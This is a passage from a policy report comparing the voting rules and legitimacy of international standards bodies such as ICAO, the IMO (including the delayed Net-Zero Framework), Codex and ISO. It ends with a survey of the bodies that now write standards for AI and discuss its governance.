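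All members have the same right to refuse, but it has more effect when a large market uses it. Losing access to the United States or the EU could ruin an airline, while few airlines would notice if a small country with little traffic closed its airspace to them. Since 1992 the FAA has checked whether other countries supervise their airlines to ICAO's standards, and airlines from a country that fails cannot open new routes to the United States. The EU has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. Much of the enforcement of the Council's minimum standards therefore comes from a few large markets.

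Article 33 also covers only the certificates of aircraft and crews. A state that departs from a standard on runway markings, weather reports or accident investigation puts no certificate at risk, so the United States faces no penalty under Article 33 for numbering runways its own way. Older aircraft designs are partly exempt too, because under Article 41 a new airworthiness standard applies only to types whose prototypes are submitted for certification at least three years after its adoption. The arrangement also relies on governments to report their differences from the standards, and not all of them do.

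### Tacit acceptance at the IMO

The IMO's rules are mostly treaties with technical annexes, so changing a rule means amending a treaty. Under the early conventions, an amendment took effect only after a set share of the parties, usually two-thirds, had formally accepted it. According to IMO's *Conventions*, amending a convention therefore often took more acceptances than bringing it into force. Governments amended the 1960 convention on safety at sea six times between 1966 and 1973, but none of the amendments received enough acceptances. In 1974 they instead adopted a new convention that included all the changes.

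The 1974 convention and others of that period use tacit acceptance instead. An adopted amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough parties object before then. The main treaty on pollution from ships, known as MARPOL, is a good example. South Africa's statute book reproduces its Article 16 in acts.co.za's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act* (1986). For a change to one of the annexes the usual steps are:

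1. A party proposes the amendment, and the IMO circulates it at least six months before the Marine Environment Protection Committee considers it.
2. The committee adopts it by two-thirds of the parties present and voting. IMO members that have not joined the treaty do not count.
3. The committee sets a period of at least ten months for objections. The amendment fails if a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up half of the world's gross tonnage, a measure of ships' internal volume.
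4. If neither happens, the amendment enters into force six months later. It binds every party except those that have declared that they do not accept it, or that they must first give express approval.

An amendment therefore needs at least sixteen months to take effect. In a typical case, parties had until 1 September 2007 to object to an amendment on oil tanker inspections, none did, and it took effect on 1 March 2008, according to the University of Oregon's *Amendments To Annex I (Condition Assessment Scheme)*. The IMO says amendments now generally take 18 to 24 months.

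Tacit acceptance mainly changes the effect of a government's silence. In a treaty with 100 parties, 30 might want an amendment, 10 might oppose it, and 60 might have no strong view and no time to deal with it. If two-thirds must accept expressly, the 60 silent governments have the same effect as the 10 opponents, and the amendment fails. Under tacit acceptance it passes, because silence counts as acceptance. The enlargement of the IMO's own Council has still not taken effect because it needs express acceptance, and only 35 states have accepted it.

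The tonnage test adds a weighted vote to an organization that otherwise gives each member one vote. Ships count towards the country whose flag they fly. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than two-fifths of the world's tonnage, and Singapore brings the total to about half. These four governments could therefore come close to blocking a rule that a hundred others had voted for. There is a practical argument for the weighting. A flag state certifies its ships and punishes their offences, so a rule that the big registries refuse to apply would achieve little.

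But tonnage is a strange measure of a country's stake in shipping, and it leaves out people who live beside polluted ports. The Marshall Islands has about 40,000 people, and a private company in Virginia runs its registry. Its government has campaigned for a levy on shipping emissions, while many of the owners who pay to fly its flag would rather not pay one. Owners can switch flags quite easily, which gives registries a reason to listen to them.

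A state that opts out of a MARPOL amendment is treated as a non-party for the purposes of that amendment. Article 5 of the treaty requires parties to give the ships of non-parties no more favourable treatment than other ships, so the state's ships are still subject to the rule when they call at the ports of countries that accepted it. As in aviation, opting out is most useful to a government whose ships stay in its own waters.

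### The Net-Zero Framework

Tacit acceptance worked smoothly for amendments on tanks, pipes and paperwork, but the IMO's plan to charge ships for greenhouse gas emissions was a much harder test. In 2023 the members agreed to cut shipping's emissions to net zero by or around 2050, and the Net-Zero Framework was meant to achieve this by amending MARPOL's annex on air pollution. *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?* (Zaritsky and Patrick, 2026) explains that the framework sets two standards for cleaner fuel, both of which tighten every year. A ship that misses the stricter standard pays a fee into a fund run by the IMO, and one that misses both pays more. Ships that beat both standards earn credits they can sell. The fund would reward the cleanest ships and compensate poorer countries for higher transport costs.

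The committee approved the draft in April 2025. The United States had walked out of the talks and threatened "reciprocal measures" against any country that backed the plan. Carbon Brief's *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero* (2025) reports that Saudi Arabia, another opponent, called for a vote and lost by 63 to 16. The 63 made up 80 per cent of the votes for and against, well above two-thirds, and Offshore Energy lists the 27 EU countries, Brazil, China, India and Japan among them. But many states abstained, and the shipowners' association BIMCO later called the support "less than impressive".

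Approval allowed the IMO to circulate the text. The committee was due to adopt it at an extraordinary session from 14 to 17 October 2025, and the dates in the draft assumed tacit acceptance. On the second day the United States asked for express acceptance, which would have required two-thirds of the parties, together holding half the world's tonnage, to send in their consent. Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* reports that Saudi Arabia supported the request and that both countries justified it by citing the deep division among delegates. Denmark, Canada, Australia, Kenya and most others who spoke wanted to keep tacit acceptance. Brazil said that express acceptance "sometimes simply does not work". China had supported the framework the day before but seemed to lean towards the American request.

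The United States was entitled to ask for express acceptance, because Article 16 lets the committee choose it whenever it adopts an amendment to an annex. The request also had some merit. Governments had agreed to tacit acceptance so that technical rules could keep up with technology, but many parliaments would expect a say over a fund that collects large sums from shipowners. However, BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) notes that under express acceptance the framework would probably have come into force much later, if at all, and that some of its requirements might by then have had start dates in the past.

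The committee never chose between the two options. Its drafting group left both in the text, according to the *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025) from LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's registry. On the last day Singapore proposed a delay, and Saudi Arabia asked for a vote on adjourning for a year. The motion passed 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions. Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions* points out that Greece and Cyprus, both big shipowning countries, abstained while most of the EU voted to continue. In Codex, the EU would have cast their votes.

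Adjournment needed only a simple majority, while adoption needed two-thirds. Adjournment was also easier to support than rejection, because a government could vote for it without opposing the framework. If the governments that voted to adjourn had all voted against adoption and the rest had voted for it, the framework would have had 46 per cent. It needed 71 of the same 106 votes, so at least 22 of the governments that voted to adjourn would have had to vote yes. This is only a rough guide, since non-parties can vote on adjournment but not on adoption.

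The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* reports that supporters also worried about winning narrowly and without sufficient authority, because states with more than half the world's tonnage could still have overturned the result by objecting in writing. The tonnage test can therefore influence a vote even if no government uses it.

### American pressure and the missing vote

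The United States registers few merchant ships, so its influence on the framework did not come from its tonnage. Opting out would not have met its objections, because foreign-flagged ships carry nearly all of its imports and would still have paid the fee. Zaritsky and Patrick think the American government objects less to a charge on shipping than to its own Treasury neither collecting nor spending the money. They estimate the cost at about $15 per American a year by 2030. The government also wants any scheme to count liquefied natural gas, of which the United States is the largest exporter, towards compliance.

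Before the October vote, the United States threatened countries that backed the fee with sanctions and visa restrictions, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). Tristan Smith, a shipping researcher at University College London, told the Baltic Exchange that the threats changed countries' positions between April and October. The drop from 63 votes for the framework in April to 49 for continuing in October fits his account, though the many abstentions in April suggest that some of the support was already weak. Delegations could also see how others had voted, which a Codex secret ballot would have prevented.

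In May 2026 Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's Secretary-General, said that members were back on track but had to "rebuild trust", according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026). The organization set aside 4 December 2026 to resume the extraordinary session. A working group met in late November but could not agree on a text. Several delegations argued there that mandatory contributions do not belong in the air pollution annex, although the IMO's lawyers had earlier advised that they could go there if the parties wished. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that on 30 November the IMO extended the committee's regular meeting into 4 December. The IMO had circulated the amendments for adoption at the extraordinary session, so there could be no vote without it.

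The regular meeting ended on 4 December with a three-page outline. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Laura DiBella, who chairs the US Federal Maritime Commission, had threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that supported the plan. Saudi Arabia and other oil producers again opposed it, and this time some large flag states did too.

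In Gao (2026), *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, Dominguez said members did not vote because they were looking for a compromise. He said forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate the later work on guidelines, implementing rules and certification. This is a serious argument, because the 2025 text left how to spend the money, and who would decide, to guidelines that members had yet to write. A minority that had lost the vote could have reopened the dispute over each guideline.

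Supporters answer that further negotiation is undoing the agreement they already had. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) warns that countries may trade away that agreement's ambition. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the compromise outline does weaken it. A single emissions target would replace the two standards until an unspecified date, and shipowners could invest in clean projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. Tonga complained that the outline only postpones the major fights. Tuvalu's Simon Kofe said his country might take the matter to the International Court of Justice.

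So far the opponents have gained more from delay than they could have by losing a vote in October 2025 and opting out. Avoiding a vote has spared the IMO an open break with the United States, but it has given governments evidence that threats work.

Article 16 sets almost all of the timetable for another attempt. The committee meets on 8 April 2027 to consider a new legal text. The text would then circulate for six months before the regular meeting of 11 to 14 October, and the extraordinary session could resume the week after. If that session adopts the text, the rules could enter into force in early 2029 at the earliest, after the minimum of sixteen months. Members now expect them to enter into force that year and ships to start complying on 1 January 2030, two years later than originally planned.

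### Codex and the World Trade Organization

Once adopted, a Codex standard goes through no objection period or other further step, and governments may copy it, adapt it or ignore it. Ignoring one carried little risk until 1 January 1995, when the WTO's Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, which covers food safety and animal and plant health, came into force. The agreement names Codex as the source of international standards on food safety. If a country's rules conform to a Codex standard, the WTO presumes that they comply with the agreement. A country may set stricter rules, but it must justify them scientifically, based on an assessment of the risk. An exporting country that wins a dispute can eventually raise tariffs on the loser's goods.

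The dispute over beef hormones clarified how much legal weight Codex standards carry. The EU banned six hormones, and Codex had limits for five of them. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body held that the SPS Agreement does not make Codex standards binding, and that a country does not bear the burden of proof merely because its rules are stricter. The EU still lost on all six hormones because it had not based its ban on a proper risk assessment. The United States then imposed duties of 100 per cent on about $117 million of European goods a year. The EU kept the ban and later gave hormone-free beef a larger quota to settle the dispute.

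A wealthy importer could afford to do this. A poor country that wants to refuse a product may have neither the scientists to assess the risk nor enough exports to absorb retaliation, so its freedom to ignore Codex is less useful. But a poor country that adopts the Codex limit is well protected against a complaint.

In a later case, Peru complained that the EU let only one species of fish be sold as "sardines", contrary to a Codex standard. The EU replied that a standard counts under WTO law only if the standards body adopted it by consensus, but the Appellate Body disagreed in 2002. Although the case fell under the WTO's separate agreement on technical barriers to trade, the ruling suggested that a Codex standard adopted by a one-vote margin can carry as much legal weight as one that nobody opposed.

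A government that would once have let a Codex text through and then disregarded it now had a reason to stop it, and exporters had a reason to push it to a vote. The Commission's narrow vote on beef hormones followed within months. The link to the WTO can't be the whole explanation, since members had already voted on hormone limits in 1991 and rejected them. But negotiations on the trade agreement were well advanced by then, and both sides could see that the link was coming.

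The threat of a WTO case has since weakened. In December 2019 the Appellate Body lost its quorum because the United States had blocked new appointments, so a country that lost a case could stall it by filing an appeal that no one could hear. Governments still fought over zilpaterol in 2022 and 2023 as hard as they had over hormones. Codex limits also matter outside the WTO, because many countries without their own food scientists copy them straight into law.

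### The IAEA's standards and its safeguards

The IAEA's safety standards are almost entirely voluntary for governments, unlike its inspection system. The standards bind a government only in projects that use materials, equipment or services from the agency. For example, a country that receives a research reactor through the IAEA agrees in the project contract to follow the relevant standards, but it may apply its own rules to a reactor it bought elsewhere. A state can also ask the agency to apply the standards to any of its own activities.

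The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and about 180 states have one in force. Each agreement is itself a treaty, and requires the state to account for its nuclear material and admit inspectors. If the IAEA's Board of Governors finds that a state has broken its obligations, it reports this to the UN Security Council. In February 2006 the board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran, and the Security Council imposed sanctions that December.

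A seat on the Board therefore matters much more for safeguards than for safety. A governor's own government may disregard a safety requirement that the governor voted for, while a vote on safeguards can lead to sanctions. This helps to explain why states fight over the Board's membership much harder than its work on safety standards would justify.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments adopted in 1994 after the accident at Chernobyl, binds its parties to general principles and to a review of each other's reports every three years, but it contains no technical limits or penalties. Countries with large reactor fleets preferred to leave the details to their own regulators.

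Some IAEA safety rules become legally binding through other organizations. The regulations for transporting radioactive material are voluntary when the Board approves them, but the IMO includes most of their content in its code for dangerous goods at sea, which its safety convention makes mandatory. ICAO does the same for air cargo. A government that ignores the IAEA's text can therefore be bound by the same limits a year or two later if it does not object in time at the IMO.

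## Evidence on speed and legitimacy

The IMO brought an amendment on oil tanker inspections into force without any objections, but it has postponed the Net-Zero Framework twice under the same voting rules. A rule's subject can affect its progress more than the procedure does, so comparing one body's fast rule with another's slow one is weak evidence about their designs. Evidence that covers many rules or organizations is more reliable, although most of it measures something slightly different from speed or legitimacy.

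### How long rules take

The most precise figures on speed come from the IETF, which publishes its protocols in documents called RFCs. *RFC Evaluation 2018* (Huitema, 2021) traced a random sample of the RFCs approved in 2018 back to their first drafts and found that they took three years and four months on average. Working group discussion took two years and ten months of that, IETF-wide consensus and steering group review took three to four months, and editing and production took another three to four months. The average in 2020 was similar, at 1,170 days (about three years and two months).

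ICAO's two-year estimate runs from initial proposal to adoption, though ICAO notes that a proposal's nature and priority can shorten or lengthen the process. The estimate may leave out much of the early work. InterPilot (2016), the magazine of the international pilots' federation, reported that the informal first phase can take years before an issue is ready for a draft amendment. According to *ICAO Amendment Process*, a guide to the terms, the Council normally adopts amendments in March, and they become effective four months after that Council session ends. States do not have to follow an amendment until it becomes applicable, which happens later.

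| Body | Drafting | Approval | Time to effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | 2 years 10 months | 6 to 8 months, including editing | No set date | Average of a random sample (Huitema) |
| ICAO | About 2 years, including approval | – | Effective after about 4 months, applicable later | Estimate by ICAO; *ICAO Amendment Process* |
| IAEA | About 6 years for the ten safety principles, including approval | At least 10 months for a guide and 13½ for a requirement, from the end of comments to publication | No set date | One case; minimums in the IAEA's procedure manual |
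| Codex | At most 5 years, including approval | More than 20 years for the BST limits, without adoption | No set date | Target in Codex's procedural manual; one case |
| ITU | – | 4 weeks if nobody raises a point of substance, at least 3 months on the traditional route | No set date | Minimums in the ITU's procedures |
| ISO | About 3 years, including approval | About 1 year for Office Open XML | No set date | ISO's usual estimate; one case |
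| IMO | – | At least 6 months | 18 to 24 months | Minimum in the pollution treaty; the IMO's estimate |

A dash marks a missing figure. Only the IETF's row gives measured averages, so the figures cannot rank the seven bodies.

Drafting took about 85 per cent of the time needed to produce the average RFC. It also took most of the six years that the IAEA spent on its safety principles, since the Board stage takes only three and a half months. Routine IMO amendments are an exception, because they can wait up to two years to take effect. The Codex limits for growth promoters are another, because the texts were finished but there was no agreement to adopt them.

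If drafting takes most of the time, replacing consensus with a vote directly saves only the months at the end, but it can also shorten drafting, because drafters negotiate with anyone who could block the text later. A group that needs 71 per cent of the votes can stop negotiating sooner than one that needs everybody to agree. The durations do not show how much of the drafting time is due to the voting rule.

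Urgency can outweigh these factors. ICAO's Council voted to ban lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft only four months after the panel refused to back a ban.

### Majority rules and output

Statistical studies avoid the problem of subject matter by following each organization over time. Much of the recent work scores voting rules with a measure that Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks helped to develop. *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks 2014) divides an organization's authority into delegation, the power that states give to international officials, and pooling, the power that states give to each other when they drop the national veto. Hooghe and Marks argue that delegation saves effort in large organizations with many tasks, while pooling depends on whether states will risk losing a vote.

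The pooling score runs from 0 to 1. It combines the rules for setting the agenda and making final decisions, and is adjusted for whether decisions bind members and whether states must ratify them. Unanimity scores lowest and a simple majority highest.

In *Decision-making in international organizations*, Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2021) used these scores for a stratified random sample of 30 organizations, half global and half regional, from 1980 to 2011. They counted the decisions of each organization's main body. They compared each organization with its own past because the EU adopts hundreds of decisions a year and the International Whaling Commission about a dozen. On their index, 1 means output matched the earlier level and a higher number means it grew. Their regressions control for fixed differences between organizations, events that affected all of them in a given year, and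 changes in staff, membership and other factors.

More pooling was associated with more output in the long run, but it had no general short-term effect. A move from the lower quartile of pooling (0.12) to the upper (0.37) was associated with a rise of 0.14 in the long-term output index. The model predicted a rise of 0.05 after the Lisbon Treaty extended majority voting in the EU in 2009. The actual rise from 2010 to 2011 was 0.04, or about 120 more decisions.

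More delegation was associated with less output, with the short-term index falling from 1.14 at the lower quartile of delegation to 1.02 at the upper. Access for firms, campaign groups and other non-state participants made no difference by itself, but it did in combination with voting rules. Widening access from the lower to the upper quartile cut the long-term index by 0.17 in organizations with the least pooling and raised it by 0.24 in those with the most. Sommerer and colleagues explain that outsiders bring information and proposals, which are of little use if one government can veto the result. The ITU's faster route fits this explanation, because firms do much of the drafting and a single government cannot stop a text at the meeting by voting against it.

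The count measures output, not speed, and a body that adopts more rules may take just as long over each. It gives a minor resolution the same weight as a major treaty change. For FAO and WHO, it covers decisions by their own governing bodies, such as the World Health Assembly, but not Codex standards. More than two-thirds of the reforms in the data changed more than one feature at once, which makes the effects hard to separate. States that agreed to give up a veto may also have already been getting on better, so output might have risen anyway.

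Panke, Polat and Hohlstein (2022) found partly different results in *Who performs better?*, which asked delegates from 49 organizations to rate their own organization. Those with independent secretariats got higher ratings for solving problems, although Sommerer and colleagues had linked delegation to lower output. The difference could arise because officials settle matters that would otherwise need a formal decision, but Sommerer and colleagues tested for this and found no sign of it. Delegates may instead value a competent secretariat for reasons that a count of decisions doesn't capture.

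According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal literature review, delegates rated organizations that decide by consensus as worse at solving problems. *Climate Negotiations Under Scrutiny* (Petri and Karlas, 2025) calls the consensus requirement the biggest obstacle to reform of the UN climate talks. The parties to those talks have never agreed on a voting rule, so a government that prefers consensus can block a change to it.

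### Why states choose the rules they do

If states choose voting rules to suit the subject, a simple comparison of outcomes cannot separate the effect of a rule from the effect of the reasons for choosing it. In *Balancing design objectives*, Blake and Payton (2015) collected the founding voting rules of 266 organizations created between 1944 and 2005. About 44 per cent began with majority voting, 35 per cent with unanimity and 18 per cent with weighted votes. The rest did not specify a rule.

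Size made a large difference. In their model, an organization with five founding members had about an even chance of choosing unanimity. The chance fell to about a quarter with 15 founders and almost to zero with more than 40. The subject mattered too:

- a security organization was 48 percentage points more likely to choose unanimity;
- a development bank or fund was 76 points more likely to choose weighted votes;
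- an organization for a single commodity, such as oil or coffee, was 30 points more likely to choose weighted votes.

A major power among the founders raised the chance of weighted votes by only 8 percentage points. Blake and Payton reason that banks and commodity bodies cannot work without their main contributors or producers, who can demand extra votes as a condition of joining. Belgium made the same argument for uranium producers at the IAEA in 1956.

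The data set includes only the founding rule of each organization's highest body. It therefore can't show whether later rule changes made a body faster, and it omits lower bodies such as ICAO's Council, which often adopt the technical rules.

### Posner and Sykes's theory

*Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014) offers an economic explanation of these choices. A higher voting threshold raises decision costs, which are the time and effort of assembling enough votes, and lowers exploitation costs, which are the losses of members who are outvoted.

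Suppose ten states vote on two drafts. Under the first, six states gain 2 each and the other four lose 4 each, so the group loses 4 overall. It passes by simple majority but fails under a two-thirds threshold, which protects the minority from a bad rule. Under the second, the same six states gain 5 each and the others lose 1 each, so the group gains 26 overall. It also fails at two-thirds, by one vote, although the six could win that vote by compensating one opponent and still gain. Agreeing on the compensation takes time, which is a decision cost.

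Posner and Sykes propose quadratic voting as a theoretical solution. Members buy votes, and the price is the square of the number bought, so one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Because each extra vote costs more than the last, a member does best to buy votes in proportion to its stake. In the example, the first draft would correctly lose by 12 votes to 16, and the second would correctly win by 30 to 4. Posner and Sykes concede that the idea may be too unusual for states to adopt soon. It would also favour rich states, since a poor country with a large stake might not be able to pay.

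Posner and Sykes's theory, as Forethought summarizes it, also predicts that groups of similar states will accept lower voting thresholds, because their members seldom want to exploit one another. It predicts the same for states that give more weight to the future, since they can tolerate losing today if they expect to win later. Posner and Sykes think these are usually rich states, so they expect clubs of rich states to have the lowest thresholds.

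The evidence for this is mixed. The theory can explain why security bodies prefer unanimity, since losing a vote can be disastrous, and why large organizations avoid it, because each added member makes decisions take more time and effort. But the OECD and NATO, whose members are mostly rich and fairly similar, decide by consensus, while most UN agencies have very mixed memberships and use majorities.

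Among technical bodies, voting thresholds rise to some extent with how far the rules bind members. Codex, whose standards governments may ignore, needs only a simple majority, while ICAO needs two-thirds of its Council and CEN, whose standards bind its members, uses a double majority. ISO doesn't fit the pattern, because its standards are voluntary and its threshold is high.

Formal voting thresholds are also a weaker guide than they used to be to how organizations make decisions. Gould (2016), in *Decision-Making in International Organizations*, coded the rules of 219 organizations and found a widespread and abrupt rise in consensus decision-making, which she argues makes decisions more opaque. The pooling scores have also risen, which is compatible with her finding if organizations adopt consensus procedures but keep a majority vote in reserve, as Codex does.

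### What surveys say about legitimacy

Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, tested whether people care more about fair procedure or good results. In late 2016 about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States rated, from 0 to 10, their confidence in the UN's work on conflict, its work on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Most first read one short, randomly assigned statement about the organization, while a control group read none.

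| What the statement described | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | 0.53 |
| Efficient decisions, such as a timely response to a crisis | 0.46 |
| Open procedure, such as public meetings | 0.43 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | 0.38 |
| Effective problem-solving | 0.37 |
| An equal say in decisions | 0.26 |

All six effects were statistically significant. The largest was about as large as the control group's gap in confidence between the UN Security Council and the IMF. Since people probably respond more to bad news than to good, statements about failures might have had larger effects.

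An equal say had the smallest effect and efficiency had almost twice as much, which is awkward for defenders of one member, one vote. But Dellmuth and colleagues compared each statement only with the control group, not with the other statements, so the ranking is less certain than it appears. Each respondent also read about one quality at a time, so the study does not show how they would judge a rule that was fair but five years late. The results also varied by field. Five of the six statements raised confidence in the IMF, only the two about democracy did so for security, and none did for climate.

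Dellmuth and Tallberg, in a book chapter on seven organizations in the same four countries, again found that information about both procedure and results changes people's views. But public opinion is only part of a technical body's legitimacy. Few people have an opinion about Codex, whose standards depend on food ministries, exporters and courts. The delegates surveyed by Panke and colleagues rated organizations as more legitimate when they gave non-state groups access or were regional.

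In the experiment, public meetings raised confidence, so the shift towards consensus that Gould describes may have a drawback. Consensus spares governments a public defeat, but outsiders can no longer see who objected or why.

*The Global Democratic Deficit* (2026), a working paper from the World Inequality Lab, compares institutions that give more votes to larger financial contributors with more equal ones such as the UN. It found that large economies can steer resources towards their preferred partners in the weighted institutions, but found no evidence of such favouritism in the UN's spending. ETSI also gives more votes to firms that pay higher contributions, but the finding applies to it only by analogy because standards bodies don't hand out money on that scale.

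### Attendance, audits and uptake

Votes on Codex standards give a rough record of how many members attend. Counting abstentions, 69 members took part in the vote on beef hormones in 1995, 143 in the vote on ractopamine in 2012, and 148 in the vote on zilpaterol in 2023. A trust fund that FAO and WHO opened in 2003 may have contributed to the increase. It at first paid mainly for delegates from poorer countries to attend, and now supports Codex work inside those countries. But the totals do not separate poor members from rich ones, and higher stakes after 1995 would have brought more delegations anyway. Attendance is also a weak measure of influence. Almost all the African members attended in 2022 and entered reservations about the aflatoxin limit, but the Commission still adopted it.

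ICAO has the best data on implementation. Since 1999 its auditors have checked whether each state has the laws, inspectors and procedures to oversee aviation. Each state's score, called effective implementation, is the percentage of applicable audit questions it passes. The world average has been between 65 and 70 per cent in recent years.

ICAO audit scores measure a government's capacity better than they measure ICAO's legitimacy. A low score usually reflects a shortage of trained staff and money, and a government may fully accept ICAO's authority and still fail a third of the audit questions. The United States has ample means to follow ICAO's standards but notifies ICAO of differences when it prefers its own. According to a working paper for the ICAO Assembly, unachievable deadlines risk undermining the value of the standards, so a faster timetable can make implementation worse.

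The usual measure of ISO's legitimacy is the number of certificates held for its standards. Organizations around the world hold roughly a million for ISO 9001, its quality management standard. Many firms get one because a large customer demands it, and few of them know how ISO's members voted. The certificates show that the standard is useful in trade, which is a form of output legitimacy, but they provide little evidence about whether the voting rule is legitimate.

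Uptake of the IAEA's safety standards can be uneven even for a single number. The EU wrote the ICRP's 2011 limit for the lens of the eye into a directive in 2013 and gave its members until 2018 to apply it, while the United States kept its old limit. The United States and some EU members had seats on the IAEA's Board, so Board seats cannot explain the difference. The IAEA also sends teams of foreign regulators to compare a country's system with the standards, but only when the government invites them, and the teams give no scores.

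The IETF has no governments to persuade. Its three years of discussion do not guarantee adoption, and many of its RFCs never come into wide use.

### A verdict on each design

Grades run from A (good) to D (poor) and assume a rule that meets some opposition. The legitimacy grade reflects how far those who must apply the rule accept it.

| Design | Example | Speed | Legitimacy | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
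| Council elected by all members, with opt-outs | ICAO | B | A | About two years to adopt, and almost every state stays inside the system |
| Council with designated seats | IAEA | C | C | Long reviews and a lasting dispute over seats, although many states use the standards |
| Consensus with no vote in reserve | UN climate talks | D | B | One group can stall a text, but nobody is outvoted |
| One member, one vote, simple majority | Codex | C | C | Members avoid voting for years, and narrow wins change few minds |
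| Qualified or double majority | ISO, CEN | B | B | Blocks narrow wins, and CEN's members accept binding results |
| Votes weighted by turnover | ETSI | B | C | Keeps large firms involved, but the EU moved key decisions to national bodies |
| Firms as members, approval by silence | ITU | A | C | Texts can pass in four weeks, often without outside scrutiny |
| Scientists advise, governments decide | JECFA and Codex | C | B | Most governments accepted the science on zilpaterol, but the decision still took years |
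| Individuals, rough consensus | IETF | C | B | Slow drafting, with open access and a right of appeal |
| Tacit acceptance | IMO | A | B | Silence counts as consent, which works until a rule has large costs |

The speed grades for the ITU and the IMO cover only approval and entry into force, because neither has a figure for drafting. Most of their texts are also uncontested, which makes both designs look faster than they would be on contested ones. Judged on the contested Net-Zero Framework, the IMO would get a D.

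The legitimacy grades are less certain, because they rest mainly on how governments and firms behaved in a few disputes. ICAO's A is the most debatable, because it depends a good deal on the right of other countries to turn away substandard aircraft and crews. A body with the same council but without that sanction might get a B.

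## Seats and votes in the AI bodies that already exist

At least seven international bodies write standards for AI, assess its risks or discuss how to govern it. ISO, the European standards organizations and the ITU handle AI under their existing voting rules. The United Nations and China have set up new bodies, and a group of governments with AI testing institutes cooperates without a voting rule.

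| Body | Who belongs | How it decides | What it has produced on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC subcommittee SC 42 | More than 40 national bodies as participating members | ISO's limits on votes for and against | More than 30 standards and reports |
| CEN-CENELEC committee JTC 21 | European national bodies | Weighted votes | Drafts for the EU's AI Act, well behind schedule |
| ITU standards sector | 194 states, with firms as Sector Members | Silence on technical texts, states alone on policy | More than 100 Recommendations |
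| UN scientific panel | 40 individuals | The experts agree on a report | Preliminary findings |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with other participants | No votes | One meeting |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 states | Consensus, then two-thirds | Nothing yet |
| International network of AI institutes | Ten founding members | No votes | Joint tests of AI models |

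### ISO and the IEC

ISO and the IEC do their AI work in a shared subcommittee, SC 42, which first met in Beijing in April 2018. It belongs to JTC 1, the joint committee that handled Office Open XML, so its drafts must pass the same two tests. The participating members include the national bodies of China and all the G7 countries, so SC 42 is one of the few places where American and Chinese delegations vote on the same AI texts. The American National Standards Institute runs the secretariat. Firms have no vote in ISO, but their employees can chair its committees, and SC 42's first chair, Wael William Diab, worked for Huawei when he took the post.

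SC 42 took more than four years to produce its standard on AI concepts and terminology, longer than ISO's usual three, even though a vocabulary ought to be less contentious than most standards. ISO published it in July 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the committee then had to start an amendment to cover generative AI.

The committee's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO published in December 2023. It requires a company to set a policy on AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks and audit itself, and it lists 38 controls to choose from. Auditors certify companies against it, as they do for ISO 9001, and Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic were certified early. The standard doesn't limit what a model may do or require it to pass any test, so a customer can learn from a certificate how a company manages AI, but very little about how its models behave. National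 bodies probably find this kind of standard easier to accept because all of their own firms could meet it.

### Why Europe's standards ran late

The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, needs more specific standards. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides on loans. Systems that follow an official European standard are presumed to comply. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards by 30 April 2025 on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. It did not ask ETSI, where firms hold votes. CEN and CENELEC gave the work to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which they had set up in 2021.

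JTC 21's first draft written for the Act, on quality management, went out for public comment on 30 October 2025, six months after the whole set was due.

The deadline was never realistic. The Commission made its request while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act. Once the Act became law, the drafters had nine months left for work that ISO would expect to take about three years.

They also could not simply copy SC 42's texts. ISO's guidance on AI risk deals mainly with risks to an organization's objectives, while the Act deals with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A bank could follow the ISO guidance and still treat loan applicants unfairly. JTC 21 therefore wrote its own standards on risk and quality management. It relied on several hundred volunteers from many countries, who mostly had other jobs and worked towards consensus. CEN's and CENELEC's weighted votes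 contributed little to the delay, because none of these drafts had yet reached a ballot.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC approved two shortcuts, hoping to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A draft that passes the vote held with its public comment round may skip the final vote and go to publication. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts and bring them back to the working groups.

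Dropping the final vote saves about two months, while the delay is a year and a half. The small drafting group probably saves more, because most of the time had gone into drafting, but it leaves fewer people to make the difficult choices. Trade unions and consumer organizations take part in European standardization without a vote, so they depend on being present when experts settle the wording. National bodies may also find, as they did with Office Open XML, that a text has changed since they voted on it.

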